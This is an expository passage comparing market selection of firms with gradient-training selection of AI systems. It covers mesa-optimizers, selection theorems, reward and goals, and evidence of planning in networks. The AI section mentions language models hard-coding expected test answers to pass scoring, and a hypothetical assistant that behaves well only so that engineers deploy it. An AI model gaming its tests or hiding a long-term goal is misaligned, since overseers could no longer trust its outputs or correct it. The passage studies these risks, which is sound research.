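When biases are partly visible, the outcome depends on the kind of information people get. The model of Heifetz and colleagues gives a bias of 1.26 if rivals recognize each other's biases in half of their encounters and otherwise know only the typical bias, and 0.26 if they recognize them in a tenth. The numbers are the same for people who sometimes face only nature, because a bias that nobody can see only leads to bad decisions.

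The claim for imperfect visibility is weaker than the claim for full visibility. *What to maximize if you must* (2007), the journal version of the general paper, says that payoff maximization "need not prevail" when people observe preferences imperfectly.

In games with a few distinct options, the accuracy of a signal about an opponent's preferences can matter more than how often it arrives. Suppose two firms each earn 2 if both use an old technical standard, 3 if both use a new one, and nothing if their standards differ. When everyone uses the old standard, a firm that switches alone earns nothing. But suppose a few newcomers prefer the new standard, using it whenever they recognize one another and the old one otherwise. They earn 3 in those meetings and 2 in all others, so they spread, even if they recognize each other only one time in a hundred. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that very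 rare but perfect signals could undermine an equilibrium in this way.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that almost uninformative signals cannot help newcomers coordinate, however often people receive them. Suppose a newcomer gains by using a new standard only if there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other firm will use it too. If newcomers make up 1 percent of the population, and a signal of who is a newcomer is barely better than a guess, that chance stays close to 1 percent, which is too low for the newcomer to gain.

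People may also fake a motive. If faking were easy, everyone would do it and rivals would ignore any display of the motive. The economist Robert Frank argued that some displays are believable because they are hard to control. For example, people may blush when they lie. Someone who could suppress such automatic reactions might lie more successfully, but could also react more slowly to a predator.

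Heifetz and colleagues model this by charging each player c times the square of the gap between the bias displayed and the real one. For the two firms, their formulas give the following results:

| Cost of faking (c) | Real bias | Displayed bias | Profit after the cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 2.58 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.45 | 12.3 |
| Too high for anyone to fake | 2.40 | 2.40 | 11.5 |

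Everyone exaggerates their bias, but rivals can work out the real bias from the one displayed. When faking is easier, the real bias shrinks and both firms earn more, because the bias was lowering their profits. For the business partners, whose optimism helped both of them, easier faking would undermine a useful commitment.

### Partly moral preferences

Even when motives are hidden, selection can favor motives other than self-interest if people meet others with the same motives more often than chance would predict. Suppose nearly all firms make 4 units and earn 16, and a few newcomers make 3.5. A newcomer earns 15.75 against an ordinary firm and 17.5 against another newcomer. If firms meet at random, newcomers almost never meet each other, so they earn less than ordinary firms. If newcomers meet each other a quarter of the time, they average about 16.2, and their share grows.

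Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out in 2013, in *Homo Moralis*, which preferences selection favors in this situation. Their agents maximize

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × the payoff if the other side did the same

The second part is a version of Immanuel Kant's test of considering what would happen if everyone acted as you do. An agent with a k of 0 is purely self-interested, while one with a k of 1 chooses whatever would be best if everyone chose it. Selection favors the k equal to a rare newcomer's added probability of meeting its own kind, above what random matching would produce.

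In the two-firm example, each firm makes 12/(3 + k) units. If k is a quarter, each makes about 3.7 and earns 17.0. If k is 1, each makes 3 and earns 18, the most that two firms can earn if they share the market equally. These hidden moral preferences push output below 4 and profits above 16, the opposite of what visible biases did. Customers pay more, as the price rises from 4 to about 4.6 when k is a quarter, and to 6, the price a cartel would charge, when k is 1.

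In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) review the literature and conclude that evolution favors pure self-interest only when people's preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that people with a rare preference almost never meet each other. Anonymous traders on a large exchange nearly meet these conditions, but two airlines that have shared a route for twenty years do not, because each has had time to learn how the other responds. The moral preferences in Alger and Weibull's model are more likely among small local businesses that copy their neighbors' habits, since a firm's competitors would then often behave as it does.

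## How strong is selection in real markets?

If competition selects firms as strongly as Friedman supposed, inefficient firms should close more often, efficient firms should grow faster, and the firms left in an old industry should differ only a little in efficiency. Economists can check these predictions with the yearly figures that statistical offices collect on the sales, workers and equipment of individual businesses, mostly manufacturers.

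### Differences in efficiency

A common measure of efficiency is total factor productivity (TFP), which compares a plant's output with all of its measured inputs:

TFP = output / (capital^a × labor^b × materials^c)

Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when the plant uses 1 percent more of that input. If two plants use the same inputs and one makes 10 percent more, its TFP is 10 percent higher.

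Productivity differs widely between plants in the same industry. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. He also cites work by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who found average ratios above 5 in China and India. If the two US plants pay the same prices for their inputs, the less productive one spends nearly twice as much on each unit it makes.

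Part of this gap comes from measurement rather than inefficiency. Most surveys record a plant's revenue instead of the number of units it sells, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. Researchers who count workers also treat ten experienced machinists and ten trainees as the same input. Syverson warns that when inputs are better than the data show, the extra output is counted as productivity.

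In Hsieh and Klenow's model, an efficient plant should expand and lower its price until it earns the same revenue per dollar of inputs as other plants in its industry. Lasting gaps in this measure suggest that something, such as a subsidy or lack of credit, is keeping inefficient plants too large or efficient ones too small. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India if those countries allocated capital and labor as well as the United States did. But errors in plants' reported figures would produce the same gaps, and their calculation doesn't correct for them.

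Selection also depends on productivity differences lasting. Syverson reports that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead (in log terms) after a year. At that rate, 8 to 33 percent of the lead would remain after five years. Economists call these leads persistent, but they fade quickly compared with the decades that selection needed in the earlier example of two growing firms. The true leads may last longer, because random reporting errors make productivity appear to change more than it does.

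### What survival depends on

The prediction about closures has the best support. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive, and that this finding is virtually the same in every country, period and industry studied.

The way productivity is measured matters here, though. Suppose two concrete plants each use $1,000 of inputs a day. The first makes 12 truckloads and sells them at $95 each, for $1,140. The second makes 10 and sells them at $120 each, for $1,200. The first makes 20 percent more concrete from the same inputs, but the second earns more, perhaps because its nearest competitor is an hour away, and so is more likely to stay open. A researcher who sees only revenue would mistake the second plant for the more efficient one and conclude that efficiency improved its chance of survival.

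*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by studying industries with data on both quantities and prices. Plants that produced more per unit of input tended to charge less, while plants with high revenue per unit of input tended to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore mixed the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and understated both.

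This is compatible with Friedman's argument because his argument was about profit. It is a problem for anyone who wants to learn good production methods from surviving firms, because the second concrete plant may have survived only because of its location.

### Do better firms grow faster?

Friedman also expected successful firms to gain resources and expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues tested this in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, using data on manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy (1991 to 2004) and France (1989 to 2004). They compared firms within industries such as footwear and machine tools, measuring productivity by value added per worker and growth by the change in inflation-adjusted sales.

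More productive firms had higher profit margins, as one would expect. But when the researchers sorted each industry's firms by either productivity or profit margin, average growth was about the same from the bottom to the top. Selection therefore seems to fail at Winter's third condition, that profit turns into growth.

Bottazzi and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how much faster a firm grows when its productivity is higher, allowing each firm its own baseline growth rate. The relationship was positive in nearly every industry, but they conclude that productivity typically accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in growth, and most often less than 3 percent.

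Those percentages look too low for Italy. For Italian meat processing, the researchers multiply productivity's share, 4.8 percent, by the 22 percent of variation in growth that the whole regression explains, and get about 1 percent. But their formula for the 4.8 percent already divides by all the variation in growth, so the answer should be 4.8 percent. The same correction raises the figure for Italian knitwear from about 7 percent to 24 percent. In several French industries, including textile weaving, the figure is below 1 percent with or without the correction.

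The regressions are also an imperfect test of selection. They include a constant growth rate for each firm, which absorbs the effect of any permanent advantage, the kind selection would act on. And a firm that wins a large order may raise its output per worker before it has time to hire, in which case sales growth causes the high productivity. The comparison of sorted firms has no such constant, and it showed almost no relationship between productivity and growth.

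Growth itself hardly persists. In the same data, a firm that grows 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year grows, on average, less than 2 points faster in the next. A permanent gap of only 2 points could exist beneath these yearly swings, but it would be hard to detect, and bad luck could easily outweigh it.

Another approach is to divide an industry's productivity growth into parts. The first part comes from firms improving while their shares of the industry stay fixed. The second comes from shares moving toward firms that were already more productive. The third is positive if the firms that improve most also gain share. The averages, as percentages of total productivity growth, depend heavily on whether one measures a firm's share by employment or by sales:

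| Country and measure of share | Firms improving | Shares moving to productive firms | Improving firms gaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, employment | 104 | 41 | −45 |
| France, employment | 121 | 63 | −85 |
| Italy, sales | 153 | −30 | −23 |
| France, sales | 89 | 12 | −1 |

Improvement within firms is the largest part in every row. A firm that lays off its least productive workers raises its output per worker and reduces its share of employment at the same time, so the negative numbers in the last column don't necessarily mean that markets select against firms that improve.

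Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2013), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, also found a weak relationship between firms' productivity and their growth in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Changes in a firm's relative productivity affected its growth more than the level of that productivity did, and selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

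The growth studies leave out some of the firms most exposed to selection. The decomposition covers only firms present in two consecutive years, and the Italian and French data exclude firms with fewer than 20 employees. Bottazzi and colleagues cite evidence that around half of new firms close within five years. The evidence so far fits Alchian's version of the argument better than Friedman's, because markets remove many firms that cannot cover their costs but do much less to shift business toward the best of the surviving firms.

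### Profits that firms leave unclaimed

Three well-known studies compare what firms did with something more profitable they could have done. This tests managers' choices more directly than productivity figures, which cannot show whether a manager had a better option.

*Does Management Matter?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial with large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent several months helping 14 plants adopt practices standard in richer countries, such as recording defects, servicing machines on a schedule and tracking inventory. Six comparison plants received only a short diagnosis of their problems. The practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the full help had opened more plants.

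Bloom and colleagues thought that owners had neglected these practices mainly because they did not know about them or did not believe them to be profitable. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms out. Tariffs limited imports, and the better firms could not easily expand because their owners did not trust outside managers and relied on relatives to run new plants.

American retailers face more competition, but they also seem to forgo profit. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, even though customers are much more sensitive to price in some places than in others. Under Robinson's formula, a product that costs $1 should sell for $1.50 where the elasticity is 3 and $2 where it is 2. DellaVigna and Gentzkow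 estimated that the median chain loses about $16 million a year by not adjusting its prices in this way.

This loss doesn't necessarily put a chain at a disadvantage, because most of its competitors price the same way. Differences in average prices between chains roughly matched what they should have been according to the estimates, so the chains seem to get their overall price level about right.

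In Texas, electricity generators submitted hourly schedules stating how much power they would sell at each price in a spot market. In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used data on the generators' costs and bids to calculate the most profitable schedule for each firm and compare it with the one it submitted. Firms with a lot at stake bid close to the best schedule. Smaller firms demanded such high prices for extra output that they often failed to sell power they could have produced cheaply. The spot market handled only a small part of the state's electricity, so a firm could bid badly there for years without endangering its business.

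### Could the errors be hidden costs?

A defender of maximization can answer that the researchers overlooked some of the costs. A small generator might need specialist traders to bid better, and they could cost more than they would bring in. A retail chain that varied its prices by store might anger customers who discovered that another branch charged less. If so, the firms are already maximizing profit.

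The reply is plausible for the small generators, since the firms with the most to gain from good bidding were the ones that bid well. It is harder to assess for retailers. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that people in the industry mentioned both concern for the brand and managerial inertia. Only the first is a cost that a profit-maximizing firm would accept. Anyone who makes this reply should say how large the hidden cost is and how to measure it, because an unspecified cost can be used to explain any behavior.

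The Indian trial provides a partial test. If the new practices had cost more than they earned, firms should have abandoned them once the consultants left. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports what Bloom and other researchers found when they returned about nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the comparison plants did. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to the other firms in the study, which suggests that imitation between competitors was weak.

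Some of the abandoned practices may never have been worth the effort. But the firms often blamed a manager's departure or directors' lack of time, so useful practices may also have disappeared when the people who understood them left.

### What happens when competition increases?

If weak competition lets bad practices survive, stronger competition should remove them. Ready-mixed concrete is a good industry for testing this because concrete hardens quickly, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. *Market Structure and Productivity* (Syverson 2004) compared local markets across the United States. Where plants are close together, builders can easily switch suppliers, so inefficient plants struggle to stay profitable. Productivity in these markets was higher on average and varied less between plants, and the least productive plants were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere.

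Competition could produce this pattern by closing unproductive plants or by making managers try harder. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tried to separate the two explanations in the same industry. If closures were responsible, competition should mostly affect the bottom of the productivity range, where plants are at risk of closing, and demand should shift more strongly toward efficient plants. Backus tested both predictions and modeled each plant's decision to close. He found no evidence of stronger selection in competitive markets. Instead, individual plants there seemed to become more productive, possibly through specialization or better management.

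Iron ore mines in the United States and Canada responded similarly when Brazilian producers began to compete with them in the early 1980s. James Schmitz (2005) found in *What Determines Productivity?* that output per worker roughly doubled within a few years, mainly because the mines changed restrictive work rules.

Trade can also cause reallocation. Nina Pavcnik (2002), in *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*, studied Chilean manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1986, after the country had removed most of its trade barriers. Total productivity rose by about 19 percent over that period. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from production moving to more efficient plants, and the rest came from improvements within plants. Protection may have kept many weak plants open in Chile, so that selection could raise productivity more there than in the American concrete industry.

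The difference between these two effects affects what we can infer from survival. If managers improve because competitors threaten them, the survivors may be efficient, but they are efficient because people responded to pressure. Alchian wanted an argument that would work even if nobody responded to pressure.

### Has selection become weaker?

The spread of productivity within industries has grown in some places. In the French data of Bottazzi and colleagues, the firm at the 95th percentile of the most unequal industry in 1991 produced 9.4 times as much per worker as the firm at the 5th percentile. In the most unequal industry in 2004, it produced 13.2 times as much. A wider spread could mean that unproductive firms are surviving longer or that innovators are pulling ahead. Lucia Foster and other economists reported in 2021 that after a surge of new firms in a US industry, the spread tends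 to widen and productivity growth tends to slow at first, but later the spread tends to narrow and growth tends to speed up.

A more informative measure of selection is how strongly a business's growth responds to its productivity. Ryan Decker and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that this response had weakened in the United States since the 1980s, even though differences in productivity had grown. Higher hiring and firing costs could explain the change, as could market power that lets a firm profit from its advantage without expanding.

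## Does gradient training select for optimizers?

Training puts much stronger pressure on a neural network than real markets seem to put on firms, because a computer can score millions of attempts and adjust the network after every batch. Some AI researchers expect this pressure to produce not only good performance but also optimizers, which is conclusion (d) above.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In gradient descent, engineers choose a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in a parameter and the step size is 0.01, that parameter falls by 0.02.

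Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but a person or program can score attempts. The network might play a game or write code, then receive a reward. Its policy maps situations to probabilities of actions, much like a firm's decision rule. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, adjust the network's parameters to make the actions in high-reward attempts more likely.

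### From policy gradients to the replicator equation

Suppose a network chooses from a fixed list of actions and has one parameter, η_i, for each. A formula called softmax turns these parameters into probabilities:

w_i = e^(η_i) / (sum over all actions j of e^(η_j))

If action i earns an expected reward of r_i, the average reward is R̄ = sum of w_i × r_i. Raising η_i increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and reduces every other probability w_j at the rate w_i × w_j. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

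w_i × r_i − w_i × (sum of w_j × r_j) = w_i × (r_i − R̄)

This looks like the replicator equation, but it tells us how fast ordinary gradient training changes η_i, not w_i. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters. To calculate it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix (the Fisher information) with w_i(1 − w_i) on the diagonal and −w_i × w_j elsewhere. These are the same rates as above, so the ordinary gradient is this matrix times the list of rewards. The inverse cancels the matrix, apart from a constant added to every η, which doesn't affect the probabilities. This leaves

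dη_i/dt = r_i

Under softmax, a probability's percentage growth rate is the growth of its own η minus the average growth of all of them, so

dw_i/dt = w_i × (r_i − R̄)

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares. An action that always earns less than another therefore vanishes.

Ordinary policy gradients behave differently from the natural gradient because of the extra factor of w_i. Suppose one action has a probability of 1 percent and earns 1, and the only other action earns 0. The log of the ratio between their probabilities rises by 1 per unit of time under the natural gradient, but by only about 0.02 under the ordinary gradient, because the network rarely tries the better action. A common second-best action can also become more probable relative to a rare best one for a while. For example, if three actions with probabilities of 50, 5 and 45 percent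 earn 0.9, 1 and 0 respectively, the first action's η grows eight times as fast as the second's.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can matter when rewards change. In one experiment, a learner tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third action that always forfeits the round. Its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds with ordinary policy gradients, but stayed roughly constant with an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation.

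If rewards stay fixed, the ordinary gradient still eventually eliminates every inferior action. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a mixture of complete policies. It also proves that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them would stay the same.

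### Where the resemblance ends

In these equations, the "population" is a set of options inside one network rather than several competing networks. This difference is smaller than it looks. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that randomly mutating a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each change according to its effect on the loss, is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise in the limit of very small mutations.

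A single network can also contain several complete ways of behaving. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts by two characters, Alice and Bob, who answered multiple-choice questions. Alice answered correctly when the question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. The model learned to respond as each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labeled A, whichever name it used. It then answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. The model had scored 65 percent before it was trained on the transcripts, so the rewards mostly selected an existing behavior instead of creating a new skill. The researchers had deliberately trained the two characters into the model, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models are mixtures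 of this kind.

Gradient training also moves in small steps, like Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper, so it may never find a new procedure in which one half is useless without the other.

The third difference is that market selection acts on whole firms, while gradient descent calculates the effect of each parameter separately. In Winter's account, a supermarket chain with excellent warehouses can spread its bad pricing as it grows. Gradient descent could correct a flaw in one part of a network without changing the parts that work well. This makes conclusion (b), that behavior is close to the best available, more plausible for a trained network than for a surviving firm. Credit is less precise in reinforcement learning when one reward arrives at the end of a long task, because training also makes the bad moves in a winning game more likely. Over many games, such errors tend to average out.

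### The argument that training produces search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the first full statement of the case for expecting optimizers. They define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so. Likewise, gradient descent searches for good parameters, and the resulting network may or may not carry out a search of its own. If the network does, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

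Their first argument is about variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and the network will face N situations that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of its own searching in each situation costs f(x), and training spreads the rest across all N situations. Each situation then receives

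(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and each bit of search ability uses up 100 of them. Putting all of P into search then supplies 100 bits to each situation, however many there are. Training without search divides P among the situations, so it supplies 1,000 bits to each of 10 situations but only 10 bits to each of 1,000. Search supplies more bits per situation once there are more than 100 situations.

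Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One of the most important is that the situations have nothing in common. A chess player who learns to protect the king can use that habit in millions of positions, so chess may contain far fewer situations, in the model's sense, than positions.

Their second argument is that optimizers can be compact. Describing a route through a long maze requires listing every turn, but a procedure for finding a route through any maze can be quite short. If training favors simple solutions, it might produce the general procedure even when the network is trained on only one maze.

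Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not select for optimizers. A task as simple as tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, not search. Search also takes time, so a network that has to answer quickly may do better with rules worked out in advance. Networks that can store intermediate results, such as recurrent networks and language models that write out their reasoning, have more time to search. Finally, gradient descent has to reach a search procedure through changes that mostly improve performance, but a large part of the procedure may need to be in place before any of it helps.

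### What selection theorems establish

A theorem could make this argument more precise. In his 2021 essay *Selection Theorems*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for theorems that show what kind of agent a process like natural selection, training or economic competition tends to favor in a broad class of environments. Such a theorem might show, for example, that the survivors must have goals of a certain form or an internal model of the world.

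*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent must succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent would. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

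The proof extracts the agent's knowledge by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70 percent of the time. Its goal is to commit to one of two outcomes, that the door will open at most k times or more than k times, and then push the door 100 times. A competent robot chooses "more" when k is 40 and "at most" when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly what probability its choices reflect.

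If P is the true probability and the agent's success rate is at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any useful model from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals with immediate results.

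Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes several of these conditions. The agent may choose at random and needs to do well only on average. It may also see only part of its environment, but then it needs something like memory. The main step is to limit how often a good agent can make the worse bet. If one outcome has a 70 percent chance and the other 30, an agent that achieves 95 percent of the best possible success rate can choose the worse bet at most about 9 percent of the time. Nayebi contrasts this with a 2024 theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which recovers causal knowledge about the environment but requires a deterministic agent that does well in the worst case.

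These theorems do not show that the agent has its own goals, since the experimenter supplies the goal. They also do not show that the agent searches. A giant table listing the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the conditions of Richens and colleagues, and one could recover the same probabilities from it. In Machlup's terms, the theorems show that a good enough driver's choices must reflect how fast the other vehicles are moving, but the driver need not calculate anything.

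Nayebi adds that no such theorem can prove that an agent must track differences its tasks never test. The theorems also assume that the agent performs well, so they describe what successful training must produce but don't show that training will succeed.

### Reward and goals

Even if training produces an optimizer, that optimizer may not pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward works by strengthening whatever computation led to it. Suppose an agent receives reward when it eats pizza. Turner calls it a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. If reward and pizza always arrive together in training, an agent that cares only about pizza receives the same reward as one that cares only about reward.

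Language models often exploit flaws in how engineers score them, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program. Some people took this as evidence against Turner's view. He replied on his website, TurnTrout, that finding an unintended solution to a task differs from seeking reward for its own sake. This seems right, but it means we cannot determine which of the two a model is doing by observing such exploits.

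Turner later limited his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Even with these methods, training could produce a network that learns to predict reward and search for it, if doing so brought more reward than simpler habits. His argument shows that high reward in training is weak evidence of a desire for reward, but it does not settle whether the network is an optimizer with some other objective.

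### Avoiding exploitation

Another argument for expecting optimizers is that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. Someone could trade it the three fruits in a circle until it had no money left. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent that meets certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximized expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If training or competition selects against exploitable agents, one might expect such maximizers to survive.

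Adam Bales rejected this argument in a 2023 paper. In a summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Riley Harris lists three claims that Bales considers false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximizing expected utility, and that we could predict what an expected-utility maximizer would do.

To avoid exploitation, an agent with thousands of preferences would have to check them all for cycles, which is worth the effort only if someone is likely to find and use one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Bales for the view that maximizing expected utility can take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits. Selection may then favor the agent that doesn't calculate, as it could in the example of the firm that spent 1 percent of its capital on analysts.

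The second claim fails if an agent can leave some options unranked. Suppose someone has no preference between jobs in Rome and Paris, even if the Rome job pays $1,000 more. She might give up the better-paid Rome job for the Paris job, then give that up for the Rome job without the extra $1,000, and end up $1,000 worse off. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a similar formal rule by Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences. It also cites work arguing that competitive markets protect people whose preferences do not fit expected utility.

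The problem with the third claim is that we can describe anything, even a bottle cap, as maximizing the goal of doing exactly what it does. The description has no predictive value until we specify the agent's goals some other way.

Wentworth acknowledges in *Selection theorems* that the consistency theorems do not directly address selection. They show that for any inconsistent strategy, some other strategy strictly dominates it, and he expects the better strategy to win, all else equal. But Hofbauer and Sandholm's Twin shows that a dominated strategy can survive when agents keep rediscovering it. The more immediate obstacle in training is that few tasks include anyone who tries to exploit an inconsistent network through a cycle of trades.

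### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris make a more cautious argument in *The behavioral selection model*, published in December 2025 through Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They don't try to derive one particular motive. They argue that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that produce behavior that gets those patterns selected. On this view, Turner's habits, a desire for reward and many other motives are competing explanations of the same success.

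Suppose training rewards a coding assistant for programs that pass a set of tests. One version of the assistant seeks high scores. Another has a long-term goal and writes good programs so that engineers will deploy it. A third has a collection of useful habits with no single aim. If all three write the same programs, they receive the same reward, so the reward does not favor any of them. Which one results depends on what was easy for training to find or common in the network to begin with. Barzdukas and colleagues' result on tied policies is a simple example, in which the policy that starts ahead pulls further ahead.

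Mallen and Shlegeris describe selection in terms of causes instead of reward, partly so that their model covers cases such as a system that generates its own training data. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that the model leaves out how AI systems might change their motives by reflecting on them. It also stresses that motives that produce nearly identical behavior in training can lead to very different behavior after deployment.

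The model is therefore a good guide to which motives training could leave in place, but by itself it gives little support to conclusion (d). The third version of the coding assistant fits the model as well as the other two do, so researchers have to look inside actual networks.

### Evidence of planning

Researchers use two main methods to look for planning in neural networks. A probe is a simple model that predicts information, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) stresses that a probe can find information about the future that the network never uses, so only an intervention can show that the information affects the network's output.

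*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applied the stricter standard to five Qwen-3 language models. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The paper counts this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write that word. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. The paper also found planning in rhyming couplets and prose, where planning increased with model size.

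Choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next means planning only one word ahead, and a model could do it without comparing several possible words by how well they serve a goal.

Stronger evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a representation of the network's plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead, and showed that it influenced those actions. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a puzzle while its plan improved, and the paper showed that training rewarded this delay. The network could also handle puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

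*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded plans from a Sokoban agent and found evidence that it formed them by something like search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then examined how a network's individual components store and extend paths. The networks learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no planning procedure programmed in. Their architecture was recurrent, so it can reuse earlier calculations, which Hubinger and colleagues had suggested would help.

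Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a network might need to learn search to play chess well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess engine Leela that proposes moves without running the engine's explicit search. They used tactical puzzles in which one line of play was clearly best, because look-ahead was most likely to appear there. They found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, and that some components carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

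Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same Leela network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play. This nearly meets the definition of an optimizer, although the behavior varied greatly with the position. Leela is also weaker evidence for spontaneous search than the Sokoban networks are, because its developers train it partly to imitate the results of an explicit search.

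A network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that a chess network "forgets", to see whether its look-ahead had failed. The paper concludes that learned habits overrode the look-ahead. A chess player might similarly see a winning sacrifice but reject it because giving up a queen is usually a mistake.

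### Evidence of heuristics

Other abilities seem to involve no search at all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models do basic arithmetic. They found a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as becoming active when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. For example, when a model adds 47 and 38, one rule might favor answers between 80 and 90 and another might favor answers that end in 5, which together pick out 85. Combinations of such rules explained most of the models' accuracy from early in training onward.

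This is a problem for the argument from compactness, because training did not find a compact general solution even though one exists. Schoolchildren learn a short procedure that adds any two numbers, but training produced a collection of partial rules instead. Perhaps the procedure was hard to reach by small steps, or arithmetic was too small a part of the models' training for the gain to matter.

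Models may also learn the right objective before they become reliable at optimizing it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) infers this from how errors change with model size. It separates a model's errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. For longer sequences, increasing model size reduced bias much more than variance.

### Do language models choose consistently?

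Other researchers test whether a model's choices fit a single set of preferences, without examining its internal mechanisms. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number representing how much the model prefers it, with random noise to allow for inconsistent answers. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems and do not just repeat biases in their training data.

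One of the strongest criticisms came from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which tested whether the inconsistencies are just noise. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. If its choices came from one ranking with simple random noise, it would choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The paper found more large violations of this rule than noise would produce, in nearly every combination of model and dataset it tested.

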